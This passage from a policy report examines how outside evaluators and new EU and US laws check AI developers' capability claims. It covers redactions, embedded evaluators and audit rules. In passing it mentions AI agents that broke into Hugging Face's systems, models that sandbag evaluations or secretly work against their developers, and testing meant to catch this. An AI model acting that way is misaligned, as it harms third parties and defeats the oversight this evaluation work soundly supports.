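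METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it rejected much of Anthropic's argument and thought the evidence was inadequate to support that conclusion. It relied instead on its own evaluations and on months of public use without any credible report that Opus 4.6 had substantially automated a dangerous field of research.

### No reruns

Of the six engagements, four were independent tests, one was a method review, one was a new analysis of the company's data, and none was a rerun. METR's recount of the survey came closest to recomputing a score.

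Independent tests are better evidence about a model, but unless outsiders rerun the company's tests or recompute its scores, readers must trust that the company graded its runs correctly and reported all of them. This matters most for tests with no outside equivalent, such as Anthropic's private bioweapons questions and its trials with biologists. Much of the outside work also examined other claims. The outside tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, covered its behaviour, so they could not confirm a low score in biology.

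The Future of Life Institute lists SecureBio, CAISI and AISI among the organisations that tested GPT-5's biological capabilities, but OpenAI had the final say on what its system card included about outside tests. Google had more control over the reporting on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its outside testers, whom it did not name, had up to five weeks with the model, with its safety filters off. They gave Google their analyses and raw data, and Google's staff rated the severity of the results and wrote the reports. Readers can't tell whether the testers would have agreed with the ratings. xAI didn't name its testers either, and the Institute found no mention of outside testing for the main models of Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

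Rival developers could in principle rerun each other's evaluations, because they have the staff and computing power that non-profits lack. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI lists misalignment, instruction following, hallucinations and jailbreaks among the subjects. The exchange did not cover biological weapons or hacking, and because each company used its own tests, this too was independent testing rather than a rerun. Neither company is likely to give the other a helpful-only model or its best attack scaffold.

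### What a developer's attestation is worth

An evaluator who can't see a developer's results can ask for an attestation, a formal statement from the company about something the evaluator can't check. During METR's GPT-5 evaluation, OpenAI answered a checklist of requests for attestations, and METR said the answers increased its confidence that its measurements weren't misleading. OpenAI also attested that METR's findings did not contradict its own.

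Suppose the auditor in the ransomware example gets 15% and the company attests that this "does not contradict" its internal results. The attestation is true if the company got 24%, since both scores are below the 50% threshold, and arguably true if it got 45%, but false if it got 55%. It therefore protects her against an outright lie about the threshold, but she still can't tell how near the model is to it. She would learn more from a narrower statement, such as that no setup the company tried scored above 30% on the forty networks.

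An attestation puts the company on record, so concealing a bad result by signing a false one is a lie rather than an omission. Some employees will know if the attestation is false, so it is more credible if they can talk to evaluators without fear.

### METR and Anthropic on a threshold

The clearest disagreement between an outsider and a developer is about AI that speeds up AI research. Developers treat this as a dangerous capability because models could become more powerful before anyone can build adequate safeguards. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

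In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading her colleagues' work and Anthropic's policy, writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

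The main figure behind METR's view is an estimate that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. The estimate includes unreleased models, so nobody outside Anthropic could have made it from public information.

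Even so, METR did not show that Anthropic was wrong. The interval includes 2, so it is unclear from the scores alone whether progress has doubled. Benchmark scores are also an imperfect measure of research speed, because they can rise faster for reasons other than AI assistance. METR's analysis depends on scores that Anthropic supplied for its unreleased models. METR also used staff surveys, in which users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Six months earlier, when Anthropic relied on such a survey, METR had doubted that people could judge such gains well.

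The two sides may differ partly because they looked at different periods, as METR's data ran until late October. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its policy.

No outside evaluator in the table reported that a model had crossed a biology or hacking threshold that its developer had ruled out. SecureBio's retest of o3 came closest, showing an improvement over o1 in virology that OpenAI's version of the test had missed. The lack of contradictory findings may mean that developers' claims in these fields are mostly right, but an evaluator with four days would have had trouble detecting that they were wrong.

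### Who decides what evaluators publish

OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with evaluators in November 2025. Evaluators may use their work for noncommercial research and education if the use reveals nothing confidential and OpenAI approves the text in writing first. Confidential information includes the contract's terms and, by default, the evaluators' own work. Under one excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. The contracts' restriction on output from unreleased models covers early checkpoints and helpful-only versions, so an evaluator would need OpenAI's permission to report that a dangerous skill disappeared between an early checkpoint and the released model.

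OpenAI says it reviews evaluators' reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy so that evaluators can see sensitive material without exposing the company's intellectual property. It points to reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular that were published after such reviews. Checking for accuracy is reasonable, since evaluators make mistakes. But a right to approve the whole text goes beyond correcting errors or removing secrets, because it also lets a company delay or block an unwelcome finding.

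Anthropic had similar powers until recently. It could have vetoed METR's review of the February risk report, but it didn't, and it redacted nothing. The same terms applied to a review of another part of the August report, and Anthropic again redacted nothing. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's written report.

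METR's 11-week study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR had the right to disclose this, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

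The material that best explains why a company's research is speeding up is also what a competitor would most like to have, so better access gives an evaluator more evidence that she can't publish. Readers of the 11-week study have to trust METR's judgement as they once had to trust Anthropic's. That is an improvement, because METR has less reason to play down the risk, but other researchers can't reproduce the conclusion.

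Critics doubt that companies will redact only real secrets. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes the law professor Lilian Edwards: "Redactions are going to be a political and commercial question, not a technical one." Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks a company that reserves the right to redact has already lost the argument on safety. Amodei answers that Anthropic may not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Outsiders cannot verify that a given redaction follows this rule, but an evaluator who is free to object publicly makes abuse riskier for the company.

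### Embedded evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place outside evaluators inside the company with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes a promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

Apollo Research had argued for such access because, until recently, outsiders often saw only the final checkpoint. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do harm inside the company developing it long before release. A test of the final model could not have caught the problems behind July's attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, because those problems arose much earlier in development.

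More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They ask that evaluators have no other significant business with the company and no pay that depends on their findings. They also ask companies to embed several organisations, let them say where they disagree, and give them the same level of access as highly privileged employees. They want evaluators to be able to speak directly to the board, publish after a time-limited redaction process, and be protected from lawsuits and loss of funding if their findings are unflattering.

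Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising these evaluations around the developer's safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or falsify in public reports. This suits rule-out claims because both sides know beforehand which result would count against the company. The principles cover models that secretly work against their developers, but a claim that a model scores below a hacking threshold would fit the same scheme.

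Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluator access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may publicly dispute. The top tier adds employee-like access, and METR is its only member.

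OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire on November 16. The terms for Apollo, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length, are considerably tighter than METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
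| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four agreed claims about whether models subvert their developer |
| Talking to staff | Much as a colleague would | Employees whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can ask for others |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Material outside the agreed claims, models and periods, and some that OpenAI may withhold |
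| Publication | No veto; redactions in narrow categories | Redactions may cover the evidence behind a conclusion |

Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. Apollo may therefore need OpenAI's attestation to publish something it already knows, whereas the attestation METR received for GPT-5 gave METR more information.

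Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, also objected that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She called the assessors' access very narrow. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements as voluntary and useful but concludes they don't meet Altman's promise.

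The agreements also barely cover capability scores. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the models' internals, which amounts to white-box access to a closed model, but mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. None of the four has agreed to rerun a biology or hacking score. At Anthropic, SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, but it is in the lowest tier and needs approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights afterwards.

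By the end of November, METR's team was working inside Anthropic, and OpenAI had signed its four agreements. Apollo had not said when its pilot would begin, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. METR's November reports on Anthropic came from a separate arrangement that began before September.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had fired three employees. A spokesperson said they had violated policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

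OpenAI disputes their account, and the public evidence doesn't show who is right. Both sides could be partly right if an employee broke a reasonable rule about confidential data while trying to help an evaluator. The effect on other staff is the same either way. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to third parties. Evaluators need employees who will tell them about a discarded run or a better scaffold. Under Apollo's terms, if someone OpenAI has not approved gets in touch, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would probably make an employee with something awkward to report hesitate.

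### Who pays the evaluators, and how few there are

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the results. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations and is funded by donations, but it accepts free model access and computing. NPR reported that METR has acknowledged this gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies. METR also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some of its own staff have close personal relationships with employees of those companies.

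Anthropic pays Accenture directly, while the non-profits in its pilots would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group since December 2025, which appears to break the open letter's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the company they evaluate. Goodfire's independence is a separate question, as Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

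Evaluators who take a company's money may fear losing the contract, while those who refuse it have to raise donations and may not be able to grow. Either can lose access, since the company chooses its evaluators. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Chiodo expects auditors who work inside a company, with a badge, a desk and invitations to Friday drinks, to find it harder to criticise people who have become almost friends.

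People with the right skills are scarce too. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that anyone with enough expertise has probably already had some contact with the companies. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, and six people can't do that at a company the size of Anthropic or OpenAI.

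The same few organisations keep appearing. METR carried out three of the six engagements in the table, is the only evaluator in Anthropic's top tier, and is one of the four at OpenAI. Its staff disagreed about how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. No other outside group has published an analysis based on the same internal data, so no independent second opinion is available.

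## What the law requires developers to open to evaluators

In all six engagements in the previous section, the evaluator depended on the developer's consent. Lawmakers in the European Union and three American states have begun to replace some of that consent with legal duties. The EU has gone furthest in giving outside testers access to models, while the American laws mostly require developers to disclose documents.

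### The EU's Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to evaluate those models and reduce the risks. In practice, these are the most advanced models on the European market. Companies can meet these duties by following the safety and security chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice or by other means. The European Commission warns that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act.

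The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to only five to fifteen developers, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*. They also warned that the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations in training might soon cover hundreds of models.

Appendix 3 of the chapter sets the standard for tests in a full risk assessment, which a signatory must carry out, at a minimum, before it puts a model on the market. Lighter tests during development don't have to meet that standard.

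The appendix first requires rigour, meaning that a test should be accurate in its own setting, informative about the world outside it, and reproducible. The glossary gives examples of ways to demonstrate accuracy, many of which address problems from earlier sections. They include using large enough samples, reporting statistical power, inspecting transcripts in detail, keeping test questions out of the training data and reporting how often human graders agree. Because these are only examples, a developer can skip some of them and still comply.

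Second, the Code requires elicitation that is at least "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice. Developers must minimise the risk of under-elicitation and sandbagging, for example by adjusting the computing budget, scaffold and tools, and by fine-tuning. At a minimum, they must match the elicitation abilities of the attackers in their scenario and the tools that the model's expected users will have.

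The first of these minimums is close to the set *E* in the rule-out claim, which contains the setups that realistic attackers could build. If the criminals in the ransomware scenario could let the model run for 600 commands, the company's limit of 200 probably falls short of what the Code requires, even if the company reports its 24% honestly. An auditor who gets 58% with a realistic setup would then have evidence against both the claim and the company's compliance. If she gets 30%, her case is harder to make, because nobody has a fixed measure of state-of-the-art elicitation.

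The Code also asks for a safety margin between the model and the point at which its risk becomes unacceptable. The developer chooses the size of the margin, but must allow for possible under-elicitation and for how accurate similar past assessments have been. Appendix 3 requires developers to test how well their safeguards withstand attack, including attempts to remove them by fine-tuning.

### What evaluators get under Appendix 3

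The appendix also lists what evaluation teams need, whether they are company staff or outsiders. They should have access "as appropriate" to the model's activations, gradients, raw output scores and written reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. They should also have relevant information, including the system prompt, training data, test sets and past evaluation results. The Code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most risks and methods. SecureBio had four days with GPT-6 Astra, a fifth of that minimum.

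The developer must also provide enough computing power for long runs and reruns, and engineers who can find bugs or refusals that artificially lower a score. This would help an auditor who has little time catch bugs like the one in Epoch AI's GPT-5 runs.

The access a company must give depends heavily on the words "as appropriate". The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing and reducing systemic risk, so a company can't refuse access to gradients merely because sharing them is inconvenient, but it can argue that a particular test doesn't need them. The levels AL1 to AL3 are one interpretation of what access is appropriate for which model, but the Code doesn't adopt them. The list also leaves out transcripts. An outside evaluator could make a good case for receiving the company's forty practice networks, but a weaker one for the 400 transcripts she would need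 to recompute the score.

The appendix requires signatories to use independent external evaluators as well as their own teams. These evaluators must have expertise in the risk and proper information security, promise to protect any commercial secrets they will see, and have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The independence requirement is looser than the open letter's, since a large consulting firm could have a joint venture with a developer without depending on it.

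The evaluators test the model under the same rules as the company, but the law doesn't require anyone to ask them to repeat the company's tests. A developer could comply fully by inviting an outside evaluator to run her own tasks, without showing her how it got the 24%.

The Code also forbids signatories to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an external evaluator's test runs without the evaluator's permission. The company may therefore be unable to investigate a surprising result unless the evaluator lets it see the transcripts.

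### Two exemptions

A developer doesn't need external evaluators if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference can be a model that was on the market before July 2025, or one that has since gone through the full risk assessment. The developer must know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. The new model counts as similarly safe or safer if it raises no materially different risk scenario, scores no higher than the reference on lightweight benchmarks (within a negligible margin of error), and has no known differences that would materially increase the risk.

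This exemption makes sense for a small or cheap model that is clearly weaker than one already on sale. But it relies on the developer's own scores, which an external evaluator would be there to check. If the developer elicited the model's capabilities poorly, the resulting low score would help exempt it from the test most likely to reveal the poor elicitation. Short benchmarks also reliably detect only large differences between models, although the Code tells developers to allow a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors.

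The definitions also seem to let small increases in capability add up across models. A developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and once the new model has had its own assessment, it can apparently serve as the reference for the next one. Wallace and colleagues raised the same worry about open-weight releases.

Under the exemption, a developer doesn't need external evaluators before releasing a model that counts as similarly safe for a given risk. The developer also doesn't have to offer outsiders the free access after release that the Code otherwise requires. If the model qualifies overall, the developer doesn't have to publish a summary of its risk report. Only the AI Office would receive the justification for the exemption.

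The second exemption applies when a developer has looked for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. It must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must then count the missing outside test as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and explain itself to the AI Office. With so few qualified organisations, some developers may need this exemption. But a company could also qualify by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept, and the AI Office would have to determine whether it had done so.

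### Access after release

A separate duty in the Code may matter more to academics and small non-profits. Once a model is on sale, a signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version, its written reasoning, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The signatory publishes criteria for choosing evaluators and can set stricter ones for the less protected version. It may provide access through an online interface, on its premises, or on hardware it supplies.

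An evaluator with this access could independently test a model that doesn't refuse her requests, which she can't do with the public product.

The company may use an evaluator's results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and may not train on them without permission. It may not retaliate against the evaluator, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing findings, as long as the evaluator follows certain rules, such as not deliberately endangering the public. The company's disclosure policy can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. OpenAI's published contract terms give evaluators much less freedom than these rules do. The evaluator starts work after the company has decided to release the model, so even a damning result can only lead the company to restrict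 or withdraw a model that people are already using.

### What the AI Office and the public receive

Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The report covers all relevant evaluation results and explains how the company ran the tests, elicited the model's capabilities and graded the results. The company must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its case for safety would no longer hold. None of the reports that Reed and colleagues assessed had done this concretely.

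The company also has to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, such as transcripts, from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are enough to see what a test looks like but not to check a score. In the ransomware example, the grading program wrongly failed 12 of the 400 runs. Five random transcripts would have only about a 14% chance of including at least one of those runs, and the AI Office would need nearly 90 for a 95% chance. It can ask for "a sufficiently large number" of further samples, so it could get enough to find the mistake if it decided to ask.

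The public receives much less. Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove commercially sensitive information. The summary needs only a high-level description of the results, so it could omit the forty networks, the transcripts and perhaps even the 24%. The Model Report also includes any available reports by external evaluators, who decide whether to publish their findings.

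### The Commission's power to test models itself

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, without relying on the Code, if the company's documents don't settle whether it has complied with the Act. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It may appoint independent experts to do the work and request access to the model through an online interface or other technical means, including the source code. A company that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

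The Commission's power to evaluate models under the EU AI Act is the strongest legal instrument for checking a score from outside. The Commission chooses its own experts, and the developer can't exempt itself by saying the model resembles an older one. If the AI Office requests the test materials as well as the model, its experts could rerun the company's test and then try a better scaffold.

By December 2026 the power was four months old, and none of the engagements in the previous section had used it. Its value will depend heavily on staff. The drafters of the safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and urged the Commission to copy the recruitment methods of the UK's AI Security Institute, which pays technical staff far more than governments usually do. Even a well-staffed office will probably test only a few models, and the public may learn little of the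 results because confidentiality rules protect what companies hand over.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act both rely on disclosure. They require large developers to adopt a safety framework, publish transparency reports and report serious incidents to the state, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The framework is the company's own policy for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, including its capability thresholds.

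Under either law, an outsider gets only documents, and the developer doesn't have to give her the model, the test questions or the transcripts. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out that neither law requires an annual third-party audit. She can review the published method and compare it with the company's policy, but if the report gives only the 24% and a paragraph about capture-the-flag exercises, she learns no more than she would from a system card.

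California passed two more laws, both about auditors, in September 2026. Under SB 813, a state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which must show expertise in assessing AI risks. These organisations may accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, but not payment that depends on the result. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, called it a "voluntary flexible framework", and the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) does not require any developer to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit.

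SB 813 defines a "covered AI audit" as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so these audits also don't extend to capability scores. An earlier version, described in an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, also counted an assessment of the model itself against an "advanced safety standard". That version could have covered an independent test of the ransomware claim. Under the enacted text, an auditor can find the company's controls adequate without running the model.

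SB 813 opens auditors' methods to more scrutiny than developers' methods. Organisations applying for designation must tell the agency which benchmarks and methods they propose to use, and designated organisations must submit yearly summaries of their standards and methods. A company may still have a reason to volunteer for an audit, because if someone sues over harm from its AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

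The other law, AB 1405, requires the state to set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029, where people can report an auditor's misconduct. From then on, according to CalMatters' summary of the bill, an unregistered person may not offer, sell or conduct a covered audit. If "covered audit" has the same meaning as in SB 813, a researcher who only tests what a model can do would not have to register. Neither law gives registered auditors any right of access.

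Governor Gavin Newsom assembled a group of experts to make recommendations in November 2026, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. He asked them whether California should require embedded evaluators at the companies building the most powerful systems, and whether it should set standards for an adequate audit. Both would fill gaps in the current laws. An audit standard, for instance, could require auditors to examine the scores as well as the controls.

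### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a shift from self-reporting to independent verification. From January 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must hire an independent auditor every year.

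In a compliance audit under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and reports whether the developer has substantially met the law's requirements, including the duty to follow its own safety framework. The developer defines the capability thresholds in that framework.

Suppose the ransomware company's framework promises ten runs on each of forty networks, with a limit of 200 commands and a threshold of 50%. The auditor confirms that the company did all this and reports substantial compliance. Another evaluator could still get 58% from the same model with 600 commands, which would make the rule-out claim false even though the audit was correct.

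The audit might cover the scores another way, because the same section of the law forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who checks compliance with the whole section could reasonably ask whether the published 24% is true and whether the company hid a run that scored 45%. But the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A company that hid the 45% could hardly claim this exemption, but one that never tried a better scaffold might, so the law may be weaker against low-effort testing than against concealment.

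The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the law. Transcripts and grading programs could qualify if she needs them to judge a statement about the results. The law doesn't mention access to the model, and "materials" would be an odd word for it, so she probably can't demand to run anything. The company may also require her to work on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. She could still recompute a score if the company let her run her own grading program on its computers, but she might not be able to take away enough evidence for anyone else to check her work.

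Within 30 days of receiving the audit, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as secrecy allows. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general can request access, but only to a redacted version. The company must keep the full text for as long as it offers the model and for five years afterwards. If the company redacted, as a trade secret, an auditor's finding that it had discarded its highest score, the officials might never learn of it.

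Illinois also requires a transparency report for each new model, with summaries of the risk assessments and their results in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". The machine-readable format would make companies' published figures easier to compare, but the law requires only summaries, not the passes and attempts on each task.

### The White House accord and a federal bill

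In September 2026, six technology companies signed an accord at the White House that includes promises about internal controls and an outside auditor or evaluator. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though an evaluator who got less access than she needed could complain publicly, as she already can under Anthropic's arrangement with METR. The accord therefore adds political pressure to what companies were already offering.

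Jefferson Public Radio reports that the Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would write testing requirements into federal law. Illinois's agency can designate a federal law that developers may follow instead of the state's, but only if the federal law requires equivalent independent audits. Congress could still override the states, even with a weaker law.

### The objection to mandatory outside checks

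Industry's main objection is that nobody has agreed on what a good audit is. At a hearing on AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce called the auditor registry "premature" because objective standards for judging auditors don't yet exist, according to Citizen Portal. It warned that a registry without them would lead to inconsistent audits and cause distrust. The objection applies more strongly to compulsory testing. Two competent evaluators could get scores of 24% and 58% from the same model, and a company could lose months of sales because of the scaffold its evaluator chose.

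The Transparency Coalition, which supports AI regulation, replied that businesses couldn't work without audited financial statements, and that registered auditors could create the same confidence in AI. The comparison works well for recomputing scores. Financial auditors check a company's totals against its records, and an AI auditor could do the same with transcripts and grades without having to settle how to elicit a model's best performance. The comparison works less well for a rule-out claim, which concerns setups that nobody has tried and so no company has records of. The lack of standards is therefore a fair reason to be cautious about making release depend on a single outside test, but a poor reason to keep transcripts from auditors.

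Some people outside industry also worry about making assessments compulsory. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they do an assessment only because the law requires it. He thinks this can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California Assembly member, worries instead that companies will test for show, and thinks strong legal requirements would prevent this. Both problems are plausible. An Illinois audit that only confirms that a company followed a weak framework would be an example of the first, and a four-day evaluation mentioned in a system card could be an example of the second.

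Even when audits are compulsory, evaluators still depend on the company if it chooses them. Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." The Illinois law and the EU Code both let the developer choose. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this to the bond market before 2008, when sellers could shop around for a favourable rating. She wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. A pool would remove the direct payment, but evaluators would also need a guarantee that they wouldn't lose access to the next model because of a bad result.

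### What each instrument makes possible

The table compares what each instrument adds to what outsiders can already do by testing the public product. "Outsiders" here includes regulators, hired auditors and independent researchers.

| Instrument | Recompute | Rerun | Independent test | Method review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, evaluators before release | If the company shares transcripts | If the company shares its tasks and setup | Yes, unless an exemption applies | Yes, of what the company shares |
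| EU Code, evaluators after release | No | Only if the tasks are public | Yes, unless the model is exempt | From published summaries |
| EU Code, AI Office | From samples, with more on request | No | No | Yes, from the full Model Report |
| AI Act, Commission's own evaluation | If it obtains the transcripts | If it obtains the tasks and setup | Yes | Yes |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No | No | No | From published documents |
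| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | No | No | Of internal controls, if the company volunteers |
| Illinois SB 315 | Possibly, on the company's terms | No | No | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| White House accord | If the company agrees | If the company agrees | If the company agrees | If the company agrees |
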